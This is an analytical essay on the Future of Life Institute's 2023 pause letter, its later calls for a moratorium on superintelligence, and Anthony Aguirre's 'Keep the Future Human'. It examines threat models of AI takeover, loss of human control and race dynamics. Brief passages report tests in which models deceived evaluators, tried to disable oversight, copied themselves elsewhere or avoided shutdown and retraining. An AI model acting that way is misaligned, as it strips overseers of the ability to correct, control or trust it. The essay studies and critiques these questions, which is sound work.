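The letter had over 1,100 signatures on the first day, according to Fortune (2023), and more than 30,000 by September. Some of the early signatures were false, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. LeCun had signed the 2015 letter. The staff tightened their checks, but in the FAQ they vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The FAQ also gives a count of over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, but Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the total at just over 1,800 signatures on the day the FAQ came out. The staff probably updated the count later without changing the date.

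No laboratory paused. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. Two months later the institute saw "no hint of a pause", and after a year Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

Governments did more. The US Senate held hearings, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on cooperation at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024.

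The institute later credited the letter with having "kick-started regulatory conversations around the world". The letter probably did make the subject more prominent, but the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, and ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that the six months had brought "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

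Tegmark was much happier. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites. The FAQ describes a pause by the competing companies as the "central hope". He could hope for a pause without expecting one, but a reader of the letter would not have guessed that one of its main organisers did not expect its central request to be met.

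### Present harms and hype

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply through DAIR within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

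They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts people from how companies already exploit workers, take data without permission, fill the internet with synthetic media and concentrate power. They traced this neglect to longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future. They also argued that exaggerating what AI can do makes people trust it too much and shifts the blame for harm from the builders to the machine. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce, and they wanted the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say.

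Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make dangers such as nuclear war worse.

The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about present harms, and listed measures against them that it had supported, including the EU AI Act. Tegmark defended the footnotes by saying that citing researchers implies their support only for the sentence where they are cited. This defence fails here because the sentence is about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase that Gebru and her co-authors reject and Dori-Hacohen considers beside the point.

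DAIR's charge that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms also goes too far. The signatories mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and unelected technology leaders, but not the treatment of workers or the taking of data. The institute may have learned from its critics, since its policy paper two weeks later opens with misinformation and discrimination, and in October 2023 it published a joint letter with the campaign group Encode Justice on both present harms and future threats.

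The two sides were closer on regulation than they sounded. Both wanted companies to be accountable for harm and synthetic media to be identifiable. They disagreed about whether systems far more capable than GPT-4 were likely to arrive soon, which no list of present harms could settle. The staff admitted in the FAQ that they might be wrong about AGI, but thought the consequences would be profound if they were right.

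### Rivals and enforcement

Other critics thought a pause would mostly help OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a limit at its level would stop OpenAI from advancing while others caught up, including companies that employed some of the signatories. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, was the most obvious person to suspect of this motive. PC Gamer reports that his foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and calls it the largest listed donor, although Vitalik Buterin's gift that year was many times larger. Tegmark found the accusation "hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

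In the FAQ, the staff replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. This answer is reasonable for countries that were far behind, but weaker for rich American companies, which could keep training models up to GPT-4's level throughout the pause.

For the pause to work, everyone also had to know where the limit was. Mitchell objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. The staff suggested measuring power by training compute, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so the policy paper had to rely on an outside estimate. Only OpenAI could tell exactly where the letter's limit was. A regulator could have fixed this by choosing a number, as Aguirre later did.

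Better algorithms pose a harder problem because they need less hardware. Tegmark told Albergotti that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI as capable as GPT-4 could in principle use vastly less power than that model did. Such savings would hardly matter during a six-month pause, but they weaken any long-term rule based on compute.

Bernoff doubted that governments would act at all. He thought that they would not cede leadership to other countries, that an international agreement would take about a decade, and that nobody should trust China or Russia to keep it. He called the letter "purely symbolic".

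Tegmark considered the problem of China "overhyped". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had been stricter with its technology companies than the United States had, because it wants to stay in power and fears that a company might build a superintelligence and overthrow the party. He thought each government could restrain its own companies out of self-interest and then negotiate with the other, as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear war. *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of one of his interviews, quotes him calling the competition "a suicide race" rather than an arms race.

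The argument works if governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that only distrusts private companies might ban them from building one and build its own. The argument also has little bearing on a pause at the level of GPT-4, which Tegmark himself did not find terrifying.

### From six months to no fixed end

Few people at the institute seem to have thought that six months would be enough. The staff conceded in the FAQ that the necessary cooperation would "undoubtedly" take longer, and the policy paper contains the same admission about its recommendations. The institute argued that a pause would nevertheless "hold the moving target still" while governments laid the foundations. But laws often take years, and if training resumed after six months, AI would be advancing again before most of them were in force.

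The institute soon began to drop the time limit. In the April paper, it said it was asking for a pause until companies had protocols to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), published on 30 May, asks for a pause without mentioning an end. The institute was responding to other campaigners' one-sentence statement, signed by many AI experts and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

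The May text goes well beyond the letter in other ways. Developers would need an audit before a large training run and a licence before release. Like drug companies, they would have to prove that a system's expected benefits outweighed its risks. Nobody could publish the most powerful models as open source without meeting strict safety requirements. States would sign treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

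Albergotti asked Tegmark whether a drug regulator was the right model, since a drug already exists by the time anyone tests it. Tegmark answered that governments also regulate dangerous research, such as work to make bird flu more infectious, before it produces anything to sell. This explains why the May proposals include an audit before training as well as a licence before release.

| Text | What should stop | For how long |
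|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Policy paper, April 2023 | The riskiest and most resource-intensive AI experiments | At least six months, and until protocols make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Statement, May 2023 | Development of systems well beyond the current best | No end given |
| Position page, May 2024 | Training of new frontier systems | Until adequate oversight, safety and regulation exist |
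| Position page, May 2024 | Development of superintelligence | At least 15 years, and until further conditions are met |

### The position page

The page of 27 May 2024 has four main points: extreme risk, concentration of power, a pause on advanced AI, and human empowerment.

On extreme risk, the institute opposes AI that could (1) do enormous harm to society, such as political chaos or a collapse of shared knowledge, (2) enable biological, nuclear or cyber disasters, or (3) escape human control. It wants licences, audits, oversight and liability, and calls regulation "the only mechanism" that can provide the necessary safeguards. In 2015 it had treated such rules as a subject for research.

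The second point covers power held by governments, companies and AI systems. Governments could use AI for surveillance, companies could become monopolies more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems able to run much of the economy for their owners could start acting in their own interests instead. The institute prefers democratic decisions and competitive markets with many participants.

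These two points partly conflict. Large companies can afford audits and licences more easily than start-ups can, and an agency that monitors the world's compute would itself be very powerful. The institute had also blamed the dangerous race on competition between companies, so it needs to explain why more competitors would help. It could answer that safety rules make competition healthy rather than dangerous, as in aviation, but the page doesn't discuss the trade-off.

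The third point demands a pause on frontier experiments, meaning the training of the most advanced systems, because nobody can predict what the next ones will be able to do. It also demands a moratorium on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a "second species" that would at best disempower large parts of humanity and at worst replace it.

If the 15 years run from the date of the page, the moratorium could not end before May 2039. The institute gives no reason for that number. It lists three conditions for lifting the moratorium:

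- Developers can give safety guarantees that match the size of the risk.
- The purpose is widespread benefit.
- People around the world have deliberated and consented.

The page is inconsistent about how strict these conditions are. In the summary, global consent must come before development. In the longer version, development should only be "accompanied" by deliberation and consent, but the safety guarantees must now be "provable". Requiring proof could make the moratorium permanent because, as the research-priorities document had warned, no proof can show that a system's formal requirements describe what people want. The institute also calls superintelligence "likely" to be impossible to align, and if so, the safety condition may never be met. The page doesn't name anyone to judge the proof or decide whether consent has been given.

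The institute rejects "responsible scaling" as an alternative. Under such a policy, a company promises to stop if its models reach a dangerous level of capability. The institute objects that the promise is voluntary, that competitors pressure the company to break it, and that the company stops only after the danger has appeared. The institute wants proof of safety before a company builds a larger system.

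With its fourth point, the institute tries to show that people would give up little under all this. It claims that AI without "runaway" general capabilities can provide the "vast majority" of what people want, including prosperity, better health and scientific breakthroughs. It wants AI for particular problems, such as curing diseases or tutoring children, rather than systems designed to replace workers in as many jobs as possible. In the insurance calculation, this reduces the benefits a halt would sacrifice, and it is the institute's best answer to ITIF's old worry about what delay would lose. The claim is plausible for tutoring but a guess for scientific breakthroughs, because nobody knows which of them will need more capable systems, and the page has no estimate. Aguirre had already developed the idea in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, first published in November 2023.

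Archived copies of the Future of Life Institute's page show little sign of later editing. Those from February and August 2026 have the same wording, apart from the number of newsletter subscribers in the footer. The page may have changed before 2026, but it still gives Tegmark and Aguirre their old titles and dates the British safety summit of November 2023 to December, so nobody has revised it thoroughly.

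### Old and new advice on the same website

The benefits-and-risks page was still online on 31 August 2026, with its advice not to impede AI. A beginner who reads both that page and the 2024 position page will find incompatible accounts of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute hopes on the older page that superintelligence might help end war, disease and poverty, provided that researchers align its goals first, but presents disempowerment as the best case on the newer one.

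The institute supports both more safety research and a moratorium, which are compatible, but a moratorium contradicts the advice not to impede the technology. The position page is the better guide to the institute's views because it is newer, dated and consistent with everything the institute has campaigned for since 2023. The older page is probably a leftover, although staff have added boxes to it.

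### The reasons for the change

Tegmark came closest to explaining why the original plan failed. He returned to the race between technology and wisdom in a spring 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, roughly transcribed in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. AI had become capable faster than many people had expected, he said, while policymaking and technical safety research had gone more slowly. Many safety researchers had counted on large language models being a dead end. They had assumed that human-level AI would need a design people could understand, perhaps one that could prove its own safety. Tegmark still thought this possible, but not at the speed companies were moving, so "we need a little more time".

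This reason fits the institute's earlier views, since its plan had always depended on finishing the safety research before human-level AI arrived. By September 2023 Tegmark was citing a Metaculus forecast of 2026, whereas the Puerto Rico poll had given 2045. He said he didn't know when AGI would come, but that company leaders and researchers were now talking about one or two years. That would be far too little time for the research. But the argument depends heavily on the forecasts, and the myths list had warned readers against confident ones.

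Aguirre gave a different reason on the letter's first anniversary. The companies had acknowledged the dangers in interviews and Senate hearings, then spent billions on larger models and lobbied against regulation. He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". The FAQ had described the companies more favorably, as wanting a pause but feeling forced to compete, and suggested that a joint public commitment would free them from that pressure. Whichever account of their motives is right, the conduct Aguirre described counts against a voluntary pause.

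He also kept the institute's early argument that safety protects the field from its own accidents. Like Russell, he cited Three Mile Island, and he added that the Federal Aviation Administration had made flying convenient and safe. He now proposed regulation as the remedy, whereas the institute had earlier proposed research.

Tegmark's remark about people who were afraid of being called Luddites suggests another reason, that it had become easier to call for a slowdown in public. He was describing other people's fears, so the remark doesn't prove that the institute's leaders had wanted a slowdown earlier. But in 2015 the institute needed the goodwill of AI researchers, and after GPT-4 some prominent researchers, including Bengio and Russell, were willing to ask for a pause.

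## Keep the Future Human: the case against building AGI

On its 2024 position page, FLI demands a moratorium on superintelligence but argues for it in only a few paragraphs. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published on 5 March 2025, makes the argument at length and extends it to AGI. He thinks that companies and governments racing to build AGI will either fight over it or lose control of it. He argues that nobody should build it until its makers can guarantee that people will stay in charge.

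### Four versions of one essay

Aguirre first posted the essay on preprint websites in November 2023, and the 2025 text is its fourth version. Its entry on SSRN, one of those websites, shows the new title next to the original posting date. The essay is now 62 pages long and has 153 notes, up from 67 in an earlier version.

The argument has changed along with the title. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) objected to "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at cognitive tasks in general. The "gates" are the limits that would keep such systems from being built.

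| | 2024 text | March 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the subtitle promises | Reasons and means for not developing superhuman general-purpose AI | Reasons and means for keeping AGI and superintelligence from being built, and an account of the alternatives |
| What nobody should build | AI that is better than people at nearly all tasks | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and superintelligence |
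| Main means | A cap on compute, with its size left open | A cap of a stated size, with oversight of compute, liability and safety standards |
| Disclaimer | The author's opinions, and not an official position | The same, but "compatible" with the institute's position |
| Use of AI in writing it | None | Claude and ChatGPT, for some editing and for finding weak points |

Aguirre's tone also became firmer. In 2024 he wrote that humanity "should" choose not to develop such AI, and in 2025 that it "must". Both texts end with the Neanderthals, the last other minds on Earth that could talk and build technology. In the 2024 text, he wrote that they died out "probably" wholly or partly because of modern humans. He dropped "probably" in 2025 without giving a reason.

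The word "compatible" in the disclaimer is also new. Keep the Future Human's *Acknowledgements* refers readers to the institute's official position, and the position page of May 2024 probably explains the addition. The two texts are fairly compatible, since both would allow superintelligence only after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. But the institute wants a minimum period of 15 years, while Aguirre sets no minimum and would heavily restrict AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

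### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Most of the institute's texts define AGI by how well a system performs. Aguirre also considers how independently it acts. He reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts a system as AGI only if it is strong in all three.

A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks with many steps or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. Strong generality means that a system has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means that a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system.

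| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Weak | Weak | Strong | No |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives | No |
| Passive model that answers questions like an expert in many fields | Weak | Strong | Strong | No |
| Expert system that works alone in many fields | Strong | Strong | Strong | Yes |

Aguirre doesn't use the chess engine as an example, but it resembles AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that he calls capable, narrow and very controllable. He does use the self-driving car, as an example of an autonomous and narrow system. Under his definition, a car that drives as well as the best human drivers would be strong in two properties, while a clumsier car would be strong in only one. The better car would therefore face stricter rules, which seems backwards for road safety.

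Under this definition, Aguirre can oppose AGI while welcoming a lot of powerful AI. A chess engine can only play chess, and a question-answering model responds only when someone prompts it. A system with all three properties could form a plan, gather the information it needed and carry out the plan without human input.

The passive model is the hardest case. Engineers can turn it into an agent with software that gives it tools and feeds its answers back to it as new questions. If this is easy to do, the model already counts as autonomous under Aguirre's definition, even while it is only answering questions. He admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

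Generality is also a matter of degree. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. It is odd to call MuZero general and a car that can drive in city traffic narrow, though MuZero can at least learn several games.

The essay gives two thresholds for how intelligent AGI must be. The abstract on SSRN describes AGI as "smarter-than-human", but the appendix requires only that a system match human experts. An autonomous system that is only as good as a competent doctor, lawyer and engineer is AGI according to the appendix but not the abstract. The appendix is the better guide because Aguirre uses its definitions to decide which safety rules apply.

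### Why companies and governments race

Aguirre thinks the AI companies are racing to automate labour. He thinks AGI could completely replace anyone who works at a computer, has little personal contact with people outside the organisation and has no legal responsibility to outsiders. Robots would take over much physical work soon after AGI began designing them.

He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators to explain why this would differ from earlier automation. Productivity and wages both rise as machines take over parts of jobs. After a certain point, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because machines are replacing workers entirely.

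Governments have joined the race for other reasons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aguirre discusses nine benefits people hope to get from very advanced AI. He regards three, cures for diseases, longer lives and fusion power, as almost entirely good. Four others, including new space technologies, could do great good or great harm. The last two, superhuman advice and superhuman coordination, are in his view polite names for AI telling people what to do.

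*Keep the Future Human* then adds a tenth item to its list, power, and argues that this is what those racing to build AGI really want. That may be wrong about some people's motives, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a company that only feared losing customers to a rival would race just as hard.

AGI would start doing damage before anyone lost control of it. Aguirre lists twelve ways it could disrupt society, two more than in 2024. One addition is that activities that used to be expensive could suddenly become trivial. Courts, for example, work partly because lawsuits cost money, and they might be overwhelmed if filing one were nearly free. The other addition is that people could come to depend on systems they no longer understand.

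He invites readers to ask three questions about each item. Would AGI make this possible in a new way or on a new scale? Would anyone benefit from causing it? Do institutions exist that would prevent it? Answers of yes, yes and no indicate a problem. Mass surveillance gets these answers because a machine could watch every citizen individually, some governments would like that, and in many countries no court would stop them.

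The test is useful for finding problems, but it can't show how likely or how bad they are. The third question covers only today's institutions, and new technologies often lead people to create new ones. Aguirre accepts that society might adapt if it had much more time.

*Keep the Future Human* has a good reply to people who trust the safeguards that companies build into their models. Those safeguards can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but they would not prevent it from being used to replace workers or concentrate wealth, because companies permit those uses and make money from them.

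### Four ways the race could end

Aguirre describes the game theory of the race as "stark". Once it has started, he sees only four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | His assessment |
|---|---|
| An agreement or an outside force stops the race | Very difficult, because each racer fears that the others will continue |
| One racer builds AGI first and stops the others | The others would see this coming and try to steal or destroy the system |
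| The racers destroy each other's ability to race | This would probably be a catastrophic war |
| Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time | Either AI takes control, or hostile powers each command enormous capabilities |

Aguirre gives most attention to the outcome in which someone wins the race, because most people who favour racing expect a victory. He argues that having AGI first would not be enough, because rivals would soon have it too. The winner would need a way to stop them. Using military force would mean war, and cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls the hope that an AI system could talk rival governments into giving up "magical thinking".

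Rivals would also act before the winner was ready. A government that believed the system would end its power for good might sabotage training runs or attack chip factories, even if that belief was wrong, and the other side would respond.

Aguirre concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in a victory for AI. He leaves out the first outcome, an agreed or enforced stop, though he recommends it and explains in a note how it could come about. Near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered nuclear attack disastrous for the attacker, and they agreed to reduce their weapons. If governments understood that AGI was a "suicide race", a phrase Tegmark had used in 2023, they would have a selfish reason to stop.

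The race could also fade because the technology stalls or investors lose patience before anyone reaches AGI. Aguirre leaves this fifth outcome off his list because he expects the companies to succeed within years.

Aguirre may overestimate how readily governments would attack. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and neither superpower started a war to settle the nuclear race. He could answer that a few bombs did not threaten to end Soviet power permanently, whereas superintelligence might. But governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over it would also be the most likely to negotiate.

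### Losing control by force or by habit

AI systems could take control, or people could hand it over. Aguirre expects a mixture of both.

A system would have a reason to take control if its goals differed from those of its owners. Engineers can train a system to say the right things, and it can learn what people value, but Aguirre argues that no method, even in theory, makes it reliably care. He compares such a system to a high-functioning psychopath, who knows what other people consider wrong and can behave well when it benefits them. The system would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Companies similarly acquire political influence to weaken regulation, even though their only goal is profit.

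This extends the argument about shutdown in the 2015 research-priorities document, but Aguirre could cite tests in which real models had deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere. That is much better evidence than the institute had in 2015. It shows that models sometimes attempt such things in test conditions, though not that they would succeed against people who were prepared.

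Another of his examples is weaker. Aguirre treats ChatGPT's refusal to help a user make a poison, even a user who works for OpenAI, as an early, harmless form of lost control. But OpenAI trained the model to refuse. A cash machine that won't give a thief someone else's money isn't out of control, because it is doing what the bank wants. The example does illustrate a real dilemma, because no system can always obey people and also always refuse to harm them.

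People could also give up control gradually, without any AI rebellion. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive adopts it too, and its advice is good "over and over again". Before long the executive's job is just clicking "yes, go ahead". Students and programmers already feel pressure to use AI because others do. Eventually people might be unable to switch off the systems that run the economy, just as they can't switch off the internet now.

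Competition doesn't always have this result. Autopilots have done much of the flying on airliners for decades, and airlines would save money by employing fewer pilots, but regulators still require pilots in the cockpit. The example supports Aguirre's argument as much as it weakens it, because he thinks only outside rules can resist the pressure.

He also addresses governments directly, arguing that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. He therefore describes AI companies as taking part, perhaps unintentionally, in the potential overthrow of every government, including their own.

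### From AGI to superintelligence

Aguirre concedes that human-level AI might be manageable, since society already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. His main worry is that AI would not stay at that level.

Aguirre expects three forces to drive AI further. Developers compete with each other, users can't risk falling behind other users, and AGI can help design its successor. The third is I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which the institute had used in its first explainers. In the 2024 text, Aguirre added a simpler route to superintelligence. Many expert-level systems that run at high speed and share what they learn might together amount to a superintelligence, even if none is smarter than an expert.

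The simpler route is more convincing because it doesn't require each generation to find a better design. But extra workers may achieve less than it implies, since even a thousand expert chemists who think very fast must wait for their experiments to finish.

Aguirre writes that the progression from AGI to superintelligence "is not a law of nature", and that people could still interrupt it if a few organisations controlled AGI and felt no pressure to race. He thinks interrupting it would be nearly impossible if AGI were widespread and highly autonomous. The case against AGI therefore depends a good deal on how many people have it and on whether anyone can stop the race after it exists.

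*Keep the Future Human* says that building AGI might go well if the builders worked carefully, many stakeholders agreed on the rules, and something prevented the system from developing into a superintelligence. It argues that none of this is possible under present conditions. Its opposition to AGI is therefore conditional, and the heading "we must not build AGI", at the end of the chapter on the dangers, is blunter than the argument under it.

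### Why alignment would not be enough

In 2015 the institute hoped that research would solve alignment before AGI arrived. Aguirre argues that even complete success would leave two serious problems. If engineers learned to build an AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted, the owner would have enormous power over everyone else. Other governments would fear that power as much as they would fear an uncontrolled machine.

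Keep the Future Human argues that AGI would threaten everyone if it were out of control, and its owner's rivals if it were under control. Aguirre thinks no existing institution could develop such a system without inviting attack. He mentions proposals for a shared international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", but sees no sign of one.

This is the strongest part of the essay, because it doesn't depend on predictions about how machines will behave. Somebody who thinks alignment is easy has just as much reason to worry about who would own an obedient AGI. It also departs from the institute's early explainers, which presented alignment as the main problem and gave little attention to whose goals the machine should serve. The question mattered to the institute when it promoted the essay. Its podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), released eight days after the essay,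 has about ten minutes listed under the heading "Why isn't alignment enough?"

The argument is less decisive as a reason never to build AGI. It would be much weaker if rival governments owned the system jointly, or if several countries had systems of similar strength and deterred each other. Aguirre thinks competitors would keep racing to superintelligence instead of settling into such a balance.

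### The slow chief executive and the fern

All of this assumes that people could not control a superintelligence. The 2015 FAQ called that an open question. Aguirre now says that there would be exactly zero examples of people controlling superintelligences, and that this "approaches a mathematical fact". The matching passage in the 2024 text is very similar but lacks that phrase. Aguirre supports the claim with two analogies and a law from control theory.

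The first analogy is about speed. The chief executive of a large company can't follow everything that happens in it, but with good managers can still understand the main points and make decisions. Aguirre asks what would happen if everybody else in the company worked a hundred times faster. During one of the chief executive's eight-hour days, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or about five months' worth. Between weekly meetings, each would do nearly two years' worth.

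No executive could supervise such fast employees in detail. But speed alone doesn't rule out control. People control computers that are millions of times faster than they are, and shareholders have some control over a company although they may meet only once a year. They do this by setting limits in advance and requiring permission for big decisions. A fast employee who is willing to wait for approval remains under control, though waiting slows the work. The analogy is frightening only if the employees are unwilling to wait or can get what they want without approval.

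Aguirre then compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company had a bylaw that said "do what the fern wants", the fern couldn't control the company, and someone would probably rewrite the bylaw soon.

The fern is memorable but a poor substitute for a person. Unlike ferns, people have wishes, can give instructions and can tell whether anyone has followed them. People would also design the superintelligence, or at least the system that designed it, whereas ferns had no part in founding General Motors. A baby is a better comparison. It has no control over its parents, but it can make its wants known, and it usually gets what it needs because its parents care about it. This comparison supports Aguirre's claim about control while leaving open whether people would be badly off without it. He accepts that a world run by AI might turn out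 well for people, though it would not be their world.

He uses the fern again to criticise the AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. In a note, the fern persuades a six-year-old to look after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same for another, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step seems to work, but in the end the company treats the fern well only if its executives happen to care about ferns.

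Small errors can add up over many steps, as they do in the story, but nobody in the story checks anyone else's work. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, so a weaker system might catch some of a stronger one's mistakes. It would help much less if the stronger system were good at hiding its mistakes.

### What Ashby's law proves

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Aguirre writes that the law "roughly" requires a control system to have as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom.

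The law itself counts possibilities. Suppose that *D* different disturbances could affect a system, and that a controller can choose among *R* responses. Each combination of a disturbance and a response leads to some outcome. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The number of possible outcomes can then never be smaller than

*D* / *R*

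The proof is that each outcome can occur only once under each response, so it can result from at most *R* disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain possible, whatever the controller chooses. To guarantee a single desired outcome, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

Knobs are therefore the wrong thing to count. One dial with a hundred settings offers more responses than six on-off switches, which have 64 combinations. The larger problem is the assumption that every disturbance makes a difference to the outcome, because in practice most of them don't. Let *k* be the largest number of disturbances that can lead to the same outcome under one response, and let *A* be the number of outcomes that people would accept. Control is possible only if

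*A* × *k* × *R* ≥ *D*

If *A* and *k* are both 1, this is the strict version again. If they are large, a controller with few responses may manage a very complicated system. A car's engine, tyres and passengers can be in countless states, but hardly any of them affect whether the car stays in its lane, so a driver needs only a steering wheel and a few pedals.

An off switch is the extreme case. If it works, one response is enough, because it stops the machine whatever the disturbance. A superintelligence might prevent people from using the switch, but that depends on its goals and abilities, which can't be inferred from Ashby's law.

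The law does support the weaker claim that people who tried to approve every important decision of a superintelligence would soon run out of suitable responses to the differences that mattered. Satisfying the inequality is also only a minimum requirement for control, because a system with the goal of escaping could look for the one situation its controllers had no answer to. To stay in control, people would have to restrict what the system could do, use other machines to help them, or give it goals that made constant correction unnecessary.

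Aguirre also mentions the related "good regulator theorem", which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970. According to the theorem, the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to each state of a system in one fixed way, and so acts as a model of the system. The model may be very crude, so the theorem doesn't imply that people must fully understand something to control it. A thermostat can heat a house by sorting all the house's possible states into "too cold" and "warm enough".

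Ashby's law therefore does not bring the uncontrollability claim close to a mathematical fact. Aguirre is more careful in a note, explaining that he wrote "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less well checked than those of pure mathematics. He also hopes that a general intelligence built very carefully, by entirely different methods, might have provable safety properties. If so, the impossibility applies to superintelligence of the kind companies are now trying to build, not to every possible kind. For further formal results he refers readers to a book by Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who had defended the Asilomar principle on capability caution.

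The case for a ban would be simple if control were mathematically impossible, but if losing control is only likely, people must weigh that probability against the drawbacks of a ban, as in the home-insurance calculation. Aguirre's arguments about race pressure and unsolved alignment could easily persuade someone that the risk is high enough to justify a ban. He didn't need the mathematical argument, which gives critics an easy target.

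### Endorsements and objections

The Keep the Future Human website carries three endorsements. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the essay for protecting both innovation and national security. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, calls it the most actionable approach to AI. Stuart Russell summarizes it as saying that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the benefits, and that they can get those benefits without it.

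The site chose these quotations, so they show who supports the essay but are weak evidence of how experts in general received it. Russell's is the most significant, since he had spent years arguing that engineers could keep advanced AI under control by not giving it fixed goals. His support for the essay doesn't mean he has given up this idea, which is close to Aguirre's hope for safer methods. His word "suicidal" is stronger than the essay's conclusion, which allows for AGI under better conditions.

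SSRN lists 1,354 downloads and 5,735 abstract views for all versions of the essay since 2023. These figures suggest a modest academic readership, but most general readers probably read the essay on its own website.

Several objections to the institute's earlier texts also apply to the essay. Yann LeCun thought AI would have no instinct for self-preservation. Russell had already answered him, and Aguirre can add that some models have tried to avoid shutdown or retraining in tests. Richard Loosemore thought a machine that knowingly pursued a faulty goal would be too stupid to be dangerous. The psychopath comparison is a good reply to him, because understanding what other people want is different from wanting it too.

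Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had accused the institute of ignoring present harms in favour of imaginary ones. The essay is less open to this charge than the pause letter was, because much of Aguirre's list concerns jobs, surveillance, false media and the power of large companies, and he says that existing systems are causing many of these problems.

Josh Bernoff had thought that no country would give up its lead. Aguirre answers that the lead is not worth having, because a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. He developed this idea in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. His answer is a good one for a government that accepts his view of control, but a government that believes it can build an obedient superintelligence will see his warning as a reason to hurry. His only remaining argument that might stop it is the danger of war.

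ITIF had warned that slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He replies that waiting is still safer, because people can build AGI later if it becomes safe, and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. That is true of humanity as a whole but not of everyone alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would come too late for some 600 million people, and nobody knows how many of them AGI could have saved.

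## Keep the Future Human: the limits it proposes and the AI it would allow

Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and to manage the general AI systems below it. A prohibition needs a limit that inspectors can check, so he defines it by the amount of compute. He doubts that people will ever agree on when a system counts as AGI, so for AGI he relies mainly on lawsuits and licences, which leave more room for judgement. He proposes four measures: compute accounting, compute caps, stricter liability and tiered safety rules.

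### Counting compute

Under the first measure, a standards organisation such as NIST, the American measurement agency, would define how to count the compute used to train and run AI. Developers would report the figures for every model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. They could start with good-faith quarterly estimates, but would eventually attach a cryptographically certified total to each model output.

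Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200s, worth $5 million. By these figures, a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100. The difference may partly reflect less precise arithmetic, since he says precision can change a chip's speed by a factor of ten. A standard would have to specify the precision, and he suggests counting 16-bit operations.

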